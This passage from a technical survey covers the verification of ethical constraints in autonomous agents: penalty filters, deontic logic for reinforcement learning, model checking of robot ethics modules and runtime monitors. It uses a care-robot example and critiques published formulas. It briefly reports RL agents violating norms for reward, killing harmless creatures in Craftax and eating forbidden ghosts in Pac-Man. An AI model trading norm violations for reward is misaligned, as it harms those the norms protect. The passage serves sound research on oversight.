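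The module receives the policy's proposed action, u_base, and returns the action *u* that minimises

(u − u_base)² + ηΨ

The squared term keeps the correction small, and the penalty weight η determines how much violations count. Suppose the policy proposes a speed of 1 and the limit is 0.5, so that φ = 0.5 − u. If η is below 1, the minimum is at u = 1 − η/2. With η = 0.6, the module returns 0.7, which still breaks the limit. At that speed the correction term is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.12, for a total of 0.21, while obeying the limit would give a total of 0.25.

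The module returns exactly 0.5 when η is at least 1. A general theorem in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) explains this threshold. For well-behaved (convex) problems, a penalty gives the same solution as a strict limit once its weight exceeds the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit were relaxed slightly. That rate is 1 here, but it depends on the proposal. If the policy proposed a speed of 3, the rate would be 5, and a module with η = 1 would return 2.5. A designer therefore needs to know the most extreme proposal before choosing η.

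The weights also depend on the units. Measuring distance in centimetres would make every violation of the distance norm count 100 times as much. The squared term is a further difficulty for the care robot, because there is no measurable distance between calling the nurse and waiting, and the designer would have to invent one.

### What the three propositions leave open

Batzorig and colleagues prove three propositions. The first is that the deviation is zero exactly when the action is admissible. The proof needs every weight to be greater than zero, but the definition allows zero, and a norm with zero weight can be broken without any deviation. The proposition also does not guarantee that the satisfaction functions express the norms correctly, and it does not cover sensor errors. The module calculates Ψ from an estimate of the state, so it can calculate a deviation of zero while the robot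 is standing too close to someone.

The second proposition guarantees that a best correction exists if the satisfaction functions are continuous and the set of possible actions is closed and bounded. It does not guarantee that the correction is admissible. In the speed example with η = 0.6, the best correction is 0.7. The proposition also does not guarantee that the robot's software will find the best correction in time.

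The third proposition concerns policies that maximise the expected sum, over a planning period, of reward minus β times deviation. It guarantees that expected guilt, the running total of deviation, never rises when the designer increases β, though it may stay the same and need not reach zero. The guarantee covers only the total, so deviation from an individual norm can increase. Suppose waiting earns the care robot a reward of 10 and breaks N2 with a severity of 3, while calling the nurse earns 8 and breaks N1 with a severity of 1. With β = 0.5, waiting scores 8.5 and calling scores 7.5, so the robot waits. With β = 2, waiting scores 4 and calling scores 6, so it calls. The total deviation falls from 3 to 1, but the robot now breaks N1, which it previously obeyed.

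If each step counts 10% less than the one before, a violation at step 50 adds about half a percent as much guilt as one at the start. Batzorig and colleagues also set the goal that expected guilt should approach zero over time. But guilt is a running total that never falls, so an agent that breaks even one norm cannot meet this goal, however much it improves afterwards.

They tested the design in a simulation in which four agents crossed a shared space to randomly chosen goals. A near-collision is a time step in which two agents are closer than the minimum distance.

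| Norms in the penalty | Near-collisions | Tasks completed | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Each agent's own norms | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| Also norms between pairs of agents | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Also a norm against group deadlock | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from adding the norms between pairs. The filter achieved little when it contained only each agent's own norms, so the choice of norms mattered much more than having a filter. The remaining 2.4% is consistent with a method that penalizes violations instead of excluding them. The simulation did not include a filter with strict limits, so it does not show whether penalties are the better choice.

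### Obligations for agents that learn

A designer can also keep the rewards for the agent's task and state the norms separately in logic. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) does this with Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, which adapts Horty's utilitarian ought to Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the usual model for reinforcement learning and specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of their results and the rewards.

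Horty's definition ignores probabilities, but the new logic compares expected values. An agent ought to see to it that *p* if every action with the highest expected value guarantees *p*. Because actions have uncertain results, *p* is usually a statement about probability. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital and should avoid a playground:

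⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(□¬*playground*)]

This means that agent α ought to follow a policy that gives it at least a 75% chance of never entering the playground. The "s" stands for "strategic". A strategic obligation depends on what every optimal policy guarantees, not just on the next action. If the best plan is to go through a door and then turn left to the pharmacy, following the whole plan guarantees that the robot reaches the pharmacy. Going through the door does not, because the robot could still turn right.

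To check an obligation, their program computes an optimal policy, removes all other actions from the model and tests whether the probability statement holds in the reduced model. For a model with 50,000 states and over three million transitions, the published checks took between 21 and 25 seconds each. If several policies are optimal, the program tests only one, although the definition requires all of them to satisfy the statement. It can therefore report an obligation that the agent does not have. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the program could check every optimal policy.

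The drone example shows a problem with deriving duties from rewards. The drone earns 10 points for each step at the hospital and loses 1 for each step elsewhere, and the wind blows it off course 30% of the time. The policy with the highest reward almost always crosses the playground. The drone therefore has no obligation to avoid the playground under the logic's definition.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat the obligation as a design requirement and modify the policy until the probability statement holds. They tried three methods:

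- Mixing the optimal policy with the one most likely to avoid the playground gave no useful compromise. Among the mixtures that met the 75% requirement, the unmixed safe policy had the highest expected reward.
- Adjusting the policy for reward and safety at the same time raised the chance of avoiding the playground to nearly 100%, but expected reward fell from 142 to just under 110.
- Improving safety whenever the chance was below 75%, and reward otherwise, kept the chance close to 75% and the reward close to 120.

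The last method is the most efficient, but the chance moves back and forth across the threshold, so a designer has to check the particular policy that the drone will use. The rewards also stay the same throughout, so if the designer ran the obligation checker again, it would still report that the drone has no duty to avoid the playground, even though the drone now avoids it.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address this by assuming a second, hidden reward that represents the norms. They acknowledge that this may be circular. Someone has to decide which courses of events earn the most hidden reward, and the natural answer is those that satisfy the formula. The reward then explains nothing, because the formula determines it.

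Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the requirement and changes the action in one state at a time. It accepts a change if the reward improves and the probability stays high enough. They prove that the algorithm ends with a policy that no single permitted change can improve, though a better policy may exist. But the proof that every change preserves the requirement has a gap, because the algorithm calculates the probability as if the robot took the new action once and then returned to the old policy.

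Suppose a robot in a corridor must eventually reach the nurse with a probability of at least 50%. From the corridor it can go to the nurse or to a charger. Visiting the charger earns a reward, but the only way out is back to the corridor. The old policy always sends the robot to the nurse, so a single detour to the charger passes the test because the robot still reaches the nurse afterwards. If the policy is then changed to always choose the charger, the robot moves back and forth between the corridor and the charger and never reaches the nurse. The designer should therefore check the final policy separately, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

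### Probabilities in the drone's other duties

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also let the drone cross the playground if its cargo passes through a safety checkpoint. Their formula requires at least a 90% chance of visiting the checkpoint if the chance of crossing the playground is 75% or more. A policy that crosses the playground 74% of the time satisfies this formula even if it never visits the checkpoint. The formula sets thresholds on the policy's overall probabilities, whereas the intended norm applies to each flight.

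Their example of a contrary-to-duty norm has a similar problem. The drone ought to have at least a 70% chance of reaching the checkpoint in its next step, and if the wind pushes it north instead, it ought to try to return to the start. But an action succeeds 70% of the time, so a drone that chose the right direction fulfilled its duty even if the wind then moved it. The check therefore shows what the drone should do after bad luck rather than after breaking a norm.

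### Constraints, rankings and weights

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares three ways of combining a risk *R* with a cost *C*. A designer can minimise *C* while keeping *R* below a limit, minimise *C* + λ*R*, or minimise *R* first and use *C* only to break ties.

A strict limit on each action gives the simplest guarantee. If the mechanical conscience had to choose from the admissible set, it would return 0.5 in the speed example whatever the policy proposed. But when norms conflict, the admissible set may be empty, and the module then needs a fallback.

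Limits on probabilities or averages are easier to meet but guarantee less. If one route always crosses the playground and a slower one never does, the policy with the highest reward under the 75% requirement randomly picks the first route a quarter of the time. A limit on the average can also allow very bad runs. An agent that breaks a norm 50 times in one run and never in the other 99 averages half a violation per run.

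*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) measures this effect in Craftax, a survival game where agents can gain points by killing harmless creatures. One of the paper's methods gives each episode a budget of violations, here one killing, and counts the game score only while the episode stays within that budget.

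| Training method | Average score | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

The weighted agent had the lightest penalty tested, which partly explains its poor result. An agent with a heavier penalty averaged 1.18 killings in its worst episodes and scored 32.9. The per-episode budget has a small advantage over the limit on the average and barely lowers the score. But the budget is only a training target, and the agent still exceeded it in 0.4% of episodes.

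Strictly ranked priorities rule out trade-offs, so no reward justifies any increase in the risk of violating a higher priority. A penalty, however large, still allows trade-offs, because some reward will justify a small enough risk of incurring it. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single number cannot represent a strict ranking across all possible gambles. They also prove that, if later rewards count for less, a ranked problem with finitely many states always has a policy that is best from every starting state and never chooses at random. Problems with limits on averages may have no such policy.

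Weights can still reproduce a ranking in a particular environment. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a result that a large enough weight exists whenever some policy minimises violations from every state. With a ranking, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Neufeld trained one agent with a weighted penalty and one with a ranking to play a small version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts was forbidden but earned points. Each still ate an average of 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for an agent trained without the norm. Most of these violations were avoidable, since adding a supervisor that blocked forbidden moves reduced the average to 0.001. The theorems did not rule them out because they apply to optimal policies, and training had not produced one.

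In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute the weights that enforce a given ranking of norms. In their test, a simulated merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas, but the only way to the market led through one. The computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger, so a reviewer who took weights as a measure of importance would get the ranking backwards. The lower-ranked norm presumably needs more weight because dangerous routes offer more goods to sell, while reaching the market is profitable anyway. The computation took about two and a half hours for a small map, and a new map would need new weights. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) have since adapted the underlying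 training technique to deep neural networks.

| Method | What a designer can prove | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit on each action | Every action the module returns satisfies every norm, as measured. | No action is left when norms conflict. |
| Limit on a probability or average | The policy stays within the limit over many runs, if the model's probabilities are right. | A few runs contain most of the violations. |
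| Ranked priorities | An optimal policy never accepts more expected violations of a higher norm for the sake of anything lower. | A tiny risk outweighs every other consideration. |
| Weighted sum | A larger overall penalty never increases the expected total deviation of an optimal policy. | A large enough reward outweighs a violation. |

Under a strict ranking of harm prevention above privacy, the care robot would call the nurse about every refused vitamin tablet, since the risk of harm is never exactly zero. With a penalty of 1 for disclosing without consent and 100 for failing to prevent serious harm, it would call only if the chance of serious harm exceeded 1%. This is more sensible, but the 1% threshold is only implicit in the ratio of the two penalties, and changing either one changes it. The hospital could instead write the 1% into the definition of a serious risk and rank N2 above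 N1 only when the risk exceeds it. A doctor could then question the figure without having to understand the penalties.

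## Proving properties of the module by model checking

Once a hospital agrees on a module's norms and thresholds, it still needs evidence that the module applies them in every situation. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thinks to try. A model checker is a program that examines every possible run of a finite model of the system. It either shows that a property holds in every run or returns a counterexample, a run in which the property fails.

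### How a program can examine every run

A model consists of states and transitions. A state records the value of every variable at one moment, and a transition links a state to one that can follow it. The revised pseudocode for the care robot has five inputs: the refusal (three values), the harm (four), the consent (three), whether five minutes have passed since the robot offered the dose, and whether the nurse has answered. These allow 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations.

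The checker starts from the initial states, follows every transition and records the states it visits. It doesn't need to explore a visited state again, so a finite search can prove a claim about runs that never end. For a safety property, such as "the robot never reads out the whole file", the checker looks for a reachable state that violates it. For a liveness property, such as "the robot eventually calls the nurse", it looks for a loop in which the robot could stay forever without calling.

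The main limit is the number of states. Each extra yes-or-no variable can double it, a problem known as state explosion.

Several of the main studies of moral modules use AJPF, a model checker for BDI agents. A BDI agent is a program that computes its choices from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. AJPF runs this program, and whenever the program requests outside information, AJPF supplies one possible answer and continues, then returns to the same point and supplies another. The formulas that state the properties to be checked can refer to the agent's mental state. For example, B(*p*) means that the agent believes *p*.

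Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property to model check. The first is that the module applies its ethical theory correctly, for example by always choosing the option the theory ranks as least bad. The second is that the module responds correctly in a given scenario, which tests whether its rules are the right ones.

### The consequence engine on a grid

The original consequence engine was a Python program for robots in a physical arena, which has infinitely many possible positions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* rebuilt it for AJPF as two rules. One rule simulates each available action and records its outcomes for each type of actor, such as "a human falls into the hole". The other goes through the actor types in order of priority, adds up the severity of each action's outcomes for that type, and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. Humans come first, so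 the engine rejects an action that is worse for them, however much it benefits the robot. From the remaining actions, the robot picks the one that takes it closest to its goal.

Adding up the scores for each person matters when two people are in danger. According to the project's development log, Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), an early version used only the worst outcome for any human. If one person was certain to fall, every action scored 10 on Winfield's scale, including one that would save the other person. Adding the scores gives 14 for saving one person by bumping into them and 20 for saving nobody.

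The simulated world was a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started along one side, with the hole between the robot and its goal. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal but could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because in this model one sometimes does. The robot first moves to a far corner, the closest square to its goal that it can safely reach. If the second human then approaches the hole, the hole lies between them and the robot, which cannot reach them without falling in. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect that moving to the corner can prevent a later rescue.

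The researchers then proved a weaker property for each human:

□((B(*danger*) ∧ B(*path*)) → □¬B(*fallen*))

If the robot ever believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never later believes that the human has fallen. The path condition excludes runs in which the hole is in the way.

This holds for both humans, which is surprising because they can approach the hole at the same moment and the robot can rescue only one at a time. But whenever that happened, the hole blocked the path to the second human, so the property did not require a second rescue. The researchers describe this as an artefact of the robot's first move. The proof is correct, but it depends partly on an incidental feature of the grid.

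The published formula also has a misplaced bracket. It reads □(B(*danger*) ∧ B(*path*)) → □¬B(*fallen*), so it applies only if the robot believes there is danger at every moment of the run. The robot cannot detect any danger until a human has moved, so the condition is never met and the formula is vacuously true of any robot on this grid, even one that ignores people. The bracket may be a printing error, but a designer who copied the formula would prove nothing about how the robot treats people.

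### A probability with the wrong label

The researchers also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They report that the first human never falls and that the second falls with probability 0.71875. They attribute this high probability to the robot's move to the corner.

The second figure conflicts with the development log. The query was `P=? [G (!brobothuman2hole)]`, where `G` means "always" and `!` means "not". It computes the probability that the robot *never* believes the second human is in the hole. In this model, the second human therefore stays safe with a probability of 0.71875 and falls with a probability of 0.28125. PRISM computed the correct value, but somebody misread it.

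According to Verifiable Autonomy, the first human's risk was 0.125 when the engine used the worst outcome and 0 after it switched to totals. Each check took a few milliseconds on a model with about 60 states. Such probabilities are useful for comparing two versions of a design, even when the model is too crude to predict what physical robots will do.

### Checking the engine without a world

To avoid depending on one grid, the researchers also checked the engine by itself, using four abstract actions. For each action, AJPF could include or omit each of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That gives 16 sets of outcomes per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions. Checking one property took almost two hours, according to the log.

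The model checker confirmed that if the engine selects an action that makes the human fall, all three alternatives do too. It also confirmed that if the engine selects an action that makes the robot fall, each alternative makes the robot fall, the human fall or the human collide. These results hold in any environment and for any human behaviour, because the checker tried every prediction the engine could receive. They do not depend on the predictions being right, so an engine connected to a simulator that always predicted safety would also pass.

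### Asimov's laws as three properties

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues applied this method to a module on a humanoid robot, the one with Asimov's laws that Dennis and Fisher cite as verified but not validated. The module chooses between tasks, each of which is a place the robot could walk to. If every task from the ordinary controller would leave a human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human.

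The module compares tasks first by how far the human ends up from danger, then by how close the robot gets to where the human ordered it to go, then by how far the robot ends up from danger. It ignores small differences once both tasks are good enough. In most trials, for example, it treated all distances from danger above 1.5 metres as equally safe. If two tasks still tie, the module prefers the shorter walk when the human is close to danger and the longer wait at the meeting point otherwise.

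Let *c*₁ mean that the robot believes task 1 is its current task. Let *t*₁ ≺ₕ *t*₂ mean that the module has calculated that task 1 is better than task 2 for the human's safety. The symbols ≺ₒ and ≺ᵣ make the same comparison for obedience and for the robot's safety. The three properties are then:

| Law | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(*c*₁ → ¬(*t*₂ ≺ₕ *t*₁)) | The robot never chooses task 1 if task 2 is safer for the human. |
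| 2 | □((*c*₁ ∧ *t*₂ ≺ₒ *t*₁) → *t*₁ ≺ₕ *t*₂) | If the robot chooses task 1 although task 2 is more obedient, task 1 is safer for the human. |
| 3 | □((*c*₁ ∧ *t*₂ ≺ᵣ *t*₁) → (*t*₁ ≺ₒ *t*₂ ∨ *t*₁ ≺ₕ *t*₂)) | If the robot chooses task 1 although task 2 is safer for the robot, task 1 is more obedient or safer for the human. |

The table follows the prose of the accepted manuscript because two of the printed formulas differ from that prose. The printed formula for the first law swaps the two tasks, so it forbids the robot to choose the task that is safer for the human and would have failed the check in AJPF. The printed formula for the third law swaps the human's safety with the robot's, so it covers only cases where the robot chose the task that is worse for the human. Such cases never occur, so the formula would pass vacuously.

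### From under a minute to three days

For two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and AJPF proved each property in 43 to 52 seconds. For three tasks, Bremner and colleagues stopped the program after a week without a result. They then added assumptions that ruled out impossible inputs. The model still had 1,708,076 states, and the three proofs took about 64, 73 and 76 hours.

The number of combinations grows with the number of task pairs. One task can be better than, worse than or equal to another on each of the three laws, and the tiebreaker has two possible outcomes, so each pair has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible results. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 54³ = 157,464 combinations before any assumptions rule some out. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁷.

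Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough for the proofs because the planner adds three, but the module adds these to the tasks it already has. In their rescue trials, the robot compared five tasks, two for objects in the arena and three for interception points. The proofs therefore do not cover the decision that mattered most in the trials.

A short proof by hand can cover any number of tasks. The module chooses a task only if it beats every other task, and a task can beat another on a lower criterion only if the two tasks tie on every higher one. If another task is more obedient than the chosen one, the chosen task cannot have won on obedience or any lower criterion, so it must have won on the human's safety. This proves the property for the second law, and the other two follow in the same way.

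A theorem prover can check such arguments. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet and Gaële Simon recommend theorem proving because state explosion makes complex systems very hard to model check. Their method turns ranked moral rules into statements that must be true in every state. In one example, a traffic light must not be green while the light on the crossing road is green or orange, and a lower-ranked rule requires it always to be green. The method produces one statement that the light is orange or red when the other light is green or orange, and another that it is green otherwise.

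The disadvantage of theorem proving is that a failed proof may mean either that the property is false or that the prover did not find the proof. When a property fails in a model checker, the checker returns a run that the designer can inspect. Mermet and Simon also object that checking a procedure for choosing between actions covers ethics only at the moment of choice. The objection fits the consequence engine, whose robot lost its chance of a rescue one move earlier.

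### A run in which the robot does nothing

All three of the properties for Asimov's laws begin with "if the robot chooses task 1", so a robot that never chooses anything satisfies them all. Bremner and colleagues therefore added a liveness property for three tasks:

◇(*c*₁ ∨ *c*₂ ∨ *c*₃)

AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The checker can supply any results for the comparisons, including cyclic ones. If task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3, and task 3 beats task 1, then no task beats both of the others, so the module's rule does not apply and the robot gets no task.

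Real distances cannot form such a circle because the relation "farther than" is transitive. If one place is farther from danger than a second, and the second is farther than a third, then the first is farther than the third. Bremner and colleagues restricted the checker to transitive results on each criterion. They also assumed that the overall comparison is transitive and that no two tasks beat each other. With these assumptions, AJPF proved in about three days that the robot always chooses a task.

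The assumption about the overall comparison is necessary because it does not follow from the assumption about each criterion. Suppose a designer replaced the 1.5-metre threshold with a rule to ignore differences of less than 10 centimetres. Three tasks leave the human 1.16, 1.08 and 1.00 metres from danger. The first beats the third on safety, but the second ties with both. If the third is the most obedient and the first the least, the third beats the second and the second beats the first on obedience, while the first still beats the third on safety. The robot would then stand still next to a human in danger. The old proof would not reveal this, because it assumes that such cycles never occur.

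Bremner and colleagues argue informally that their comparisons satisfy the assumptions. They also assume that no two tasks ever have exactly the same value on any measure, since a tie would also leave the robot without a task. A separate program can check for broken assumptions while the robot runs.

### An error the proofs cannot detect

The manuscript's Definition 3 specifies when one task is better than another on a single measure, but its inequalities are reversed. For distances from danger, where more is better, task 1 counts as better if it is below the threshold and task 2 is above it. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, a task that leaves the human half a metre from danger would therefore count as better than one that leaves them two metres away. The inequalities for distance to the robot's objective, where less is better, are also reversed. The accompanying prose describes both cases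 correctly.

A robot programmed from the printed definition would guide people towards danger, yet all three proofs would still succeed. AJPF supplies "task 1 is better", "task 2 is better" or "neither" as an input, without calculating any distances, and checks what the module does with it. Bremner and colleagues chose this approach because arbitrary numbers could make the number of states infinite. The robot did protect the human in the trials, so the error is probably only in the manuscript. Physical trials showed this, but a test with two distances would have been enough.

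### The best plan the aircraft knows

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved that an agent chooses the most ethical available plan, to the best of its beliefs. It therefore picks an unethical plan only if it knows of none better. Their earlier prototype, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, shows how such a proof works.

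The agent flies an uncrewed aircraft and normally follows the rules of the air. When another aircraft approaches head-on, it turns right, as the rules require. If that fails, it asks a planner for other routes, each with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate:

- Turning left breaks the rule about turning right.
- An emergency landing breaks the minimum height rule and risks hitting objects on the ground and other aircraft.
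- Returning to base risks hitting another aircraft.

Colliding with another aircraft ranks as the worst violation, so the agent tries turning left first. If the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base. Returning carries the same worst risk as an emergency landing but violates nothing else.

The researchers proved one property for each concern. For collisions with aircraft, it is:

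□(B(*risks aircraft*) → B(*all untried plans risk aircraft*))

AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which plans could succeed or fail. The model had only 54 states, and each proof took 21 to 25 seconds. The word "untried" limits the result to routes that the planner supplied. The proof still holds if the planner misses a harmless route or leaves a concern off a list.

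Unlike the properties for Asimov's laws, these can expose a reversed ranking because they refer to the concerns directly instead of using the program's ranking. In another scenario from the same article, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Damaging itself should be the least serious violation and hitting a crewed aircraft the most serious, but the printed program reverses these ranks. The agent would therefore roll straight into the crewed aircraft instead of turning left into the runway lights. A property of the same form would fail because turning left does not risk hitting a crewed aircraft.

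### Some runs or all runs

In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith label an aircraft's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, then check a model of them. Their 2025 prototype covers an uncrewed aircraft that must avoid obstacles on its way to take-off. The model checker NuSMV took about 41 to 116 milliseconds for each of six queries, with 3 to 40 obstacles.

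The speed is encouraging, but the queries establish little about ethics. Five of the six test only whether something happens in at least one run, such as the aircraft eventually taking off. An aircraft that takes off safely in one run and hits a vehicle in another would pass. The only query about all runs tests whether the aircraft never travels 250 metres.

Before the check, an algorithm also removes every transition that involves a forbidden action and makes the aircraft stay where it is instead, so no query can find a forbidden action. This is a reasonable way to search for an acceptable route, but to check a controller, the designer would have to keep the forbidden transitions in the model and prove that the controller never takes them.

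### Evacuating in a fire

A property can also specify the right response to a scenario. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, checked a smart home whose values change with the situation. People benefit from being able to see in the evening, for example, but not while they are asleep. The checker tried every sequence of changes between situations, and the property was:

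□(B(*fire*) → ◇D(*evacuate*))

D means that the agent has attempted an action. The property held for a utilitarian version of the house and for a Kantian one, which may not use people merely as a means. Residents could later change the house's values and repeat the check. If the property then failed, the counterexample would be a situation in which the new values leave people in a burning house.

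The formula has no deadline, and it allows the house to evacuate everyone when there is no fire. Needless evacuations matter here because the Kantian principle only rules actions out. On a quiet evening it permits both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, so the researchers had to add utilitarian scores to choose between them. If fire is the only reason to evacuate, preventing needless evacuations requires a separate property, □(D(*evacuate*) → B(*fire*)).

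### Three properties for the care robot

The care robot's revised pseudocode is short enough to check by reasoning through it line by line. In these properties, *refuses* is true only at the moment the patient turns down a dose. If it stayed true afterwards, N2 would require another call even after the nurse had answered.

| Norm | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N3 | □¬(*the module permits disclosing unapproved items*) | Holds |
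| N1 | □((*the module permits disclosure* ∧ *consent is not given*) → (*refusal is yes or unclear* ∧ *harm is serious or unknown*)) | Holds |
| N2 | □((*refuses* ∧ *harm is serious*) → ◇*notify*) | Fails |

The property for N1 also allows disclosure when the refusal is unclear or the harm is unknown, so it is weaker than what the hospital wanted. A checker would reject the stronger version and return the case of the sleeping patient and the unlisted vitamin tablet as a counterexample.

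For N2, the checker might first return a run in which the nurse has answered before the robot has ever called. This cannot happen, so the designer adds the assumption that the nurse answers only after a call. The next counterexample is real. The patient has withheld consent throughout:

| Time | Event | Has the nurse answered? | Module's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The patient refuses a blood thinner. | No | Notify the nurse, disclose only approved items |
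| 9:02 | The nurse answers. | Yes | Disclose nothing |
| 21:00 | The patient refuses the evening dose. | Yes | Disclose nothing |
| Later | Nothing changes. | Yes | Disclose nothing, forever |

A counterexample is easiest to read backwards from the failure. The robot does not call in the evening because line 6 of the pseudocode requires that the nurse has not answered. The nurse answered about the morning dose, and nothing resets that input. To make the property hold, the designer should change line 6 to "the nurse has not answered about this dose" and specify in the module's signature that the value resets whenever the robot offers a new dose.

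A reviewer who examined the 144 input combinations one at a time would probably miss this fault, because it seems right not to call again once the nurse has answered, and the error appears only in a sequence with two refusals.

### Acting rightly and acting rightly given one's beliefs

The property for N2 refers to the harm as the module receives it, so it can hold even if the drug table is wrong. In a workshop talk, Fisher said that verifying an agent shows "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", not what the system does.

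To reach a conclusion about the patient, the designer needs two further premises. Let *danger* mean that a patient refuses a dose and this risks serious harm:

```
1  □(danger → B(danger))        the robot detects every danger
2  □(B(danger) → ◇call)         proved by model checking
3  □(call → ◇informed)          every call reaches the nurse
4  □(danger → ◇informed)        from 1, 2 and 3
```

Line 4 means that the robot acts rightly, while line 2 means only that it acts rightly given its beliefs. Lines 1 and 3 are claims about the drug table, the sensors, the phone and the ward. Pharmacists and engineers have to support them with other evidence, such as audits and trials.

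Privacy depends on the opposite premise, □(B(*danger*) → *danger*), which means that the robot never wrongly believes that a patient is in danger. If it does, it discloses health information without consent or good reason, although it has acted rightly given its beliefs. Treating unknown harm as serious makes line 1 more likely to be true and this premise less likely. The model checker can prove that the module follows either policy, but the hospital has to decide which mistake is worse.

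## Monitoring and enforcing the specification while the agent runs

A model checker can explore every run of the care robot's module because the module has only 144 input combinations, but nobody can do this for a large planner or a learned policy. The proof about the module also relies on a model of the ward, and the real ward may behave differently. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* calls this difference the "reality gap" and recommends checking the running system as well.

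A runtime monitor receives events from the agent and compares them with the specification. It checks only the current run, so it can be much simpler than the agent. Designers can often reuse the formulas they wrote for the model checker.

### From a formula to a monitor

A monitor can use formula progression, which *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves correct for temporal logic. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. It keeps □*p* and adds whatever *p* requires now. It drops ◇[0,5] *p* if *p* is true now, and otherwise replaces it with ◇[0,4] *p* after one unit of time. If no time is left and *p* is still false, the whole formula becomes false.

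Take N2 with its ten-minute deadline, where *r* is again the refusal, *s* the serious risk and *n* the call to the nurse:

φ = □((*r* ∧ *s*) → ◇[0,10] *n*)

Suppose the hospital deployed the pseudocode without repairing the fault that model checking revealed, so the robot never calls about the evening dose. The monitor receives one report per minute:

| Time | Event | What the rest of the run must satisfy | Verdict |
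|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The patient refuses a blood thinner. | φ ∧ ◇[0,9] *n* | Inconclusive |
| 9:01 | The robot calls the nurse. | φ | Inconclusive |
| 21:00 | The patient refuses the evening dose. | φ ∧ ◇[0,9] *n* | Inconclusive |
| 21:01 | Nothing | φ ∧ ◇[0,8] *n* | Inconclusive |
| 21:09 | Nothing | φ ∧ ◇[0,0] *n* | Inconclusive |
| 21:10 | Nothing | False | Violated |

A designer can also convert the formula into a state machine in advance. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives a procedure for building a monitor that is as small as possible and reaches each verdict as early as possible. The software package *LTL3 Tools* is based on that work. The monitor for N2 needs twelve states: one when no call is due, ten for the minutes remaining before a deadline, and one for a violation.

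A second refusal needs no extra states, because a call that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. But if a patient refuses two drugs within ten minutes, a single call about either one satisfies the formula. A hospital that wants the nurse to hear about both has to name the dose in the formula.

### What a finite run can settle

A monitor may return "true" or "false" only if nothing that happens later could change the verdict, as *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) explains. Otherwise, it returns "inconclusive". For a safety property such as N3, the monitor can report a violation but never final success, because the robot might still disclose too much later. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) describes the counterpart, co-safety properties. If a run satisfies a co-safety property, a finite part of the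 run is enough to show it. For example, a monitor can confirm the property "the robot eventually notifies the nurse" but can never refute it.

If N2 had no deadline, a monitor could never report that the robot had violated it, because the robot might still call, or that the robot had satisfied it, because the robot might ignore the next refusal. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives a simpler example, the property that something happens infinitely often, which no finite run can establish.

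A model checker can still prove or refute N2 without the deadline, because it can find a loop in which the robot never calls. A designer who moves a formula from the model checker to a monitor should therefore check that the formula is monitorable. *Runtime Verification* (2026) defines a formula as monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation leads to a final verdict. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are their combinations with "and", "or" and "not".

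The verdict "inconclusive" can also leave out useful information. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a version that replaces it with "presumably true" for a safety property not yet violated and "presumably false" for a co-safety property not yet satisfied. A nurse's display could then distinguish a shift with no violations so far from one in which a required call is still outstanding.

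### Watching the assumptions behind a proof

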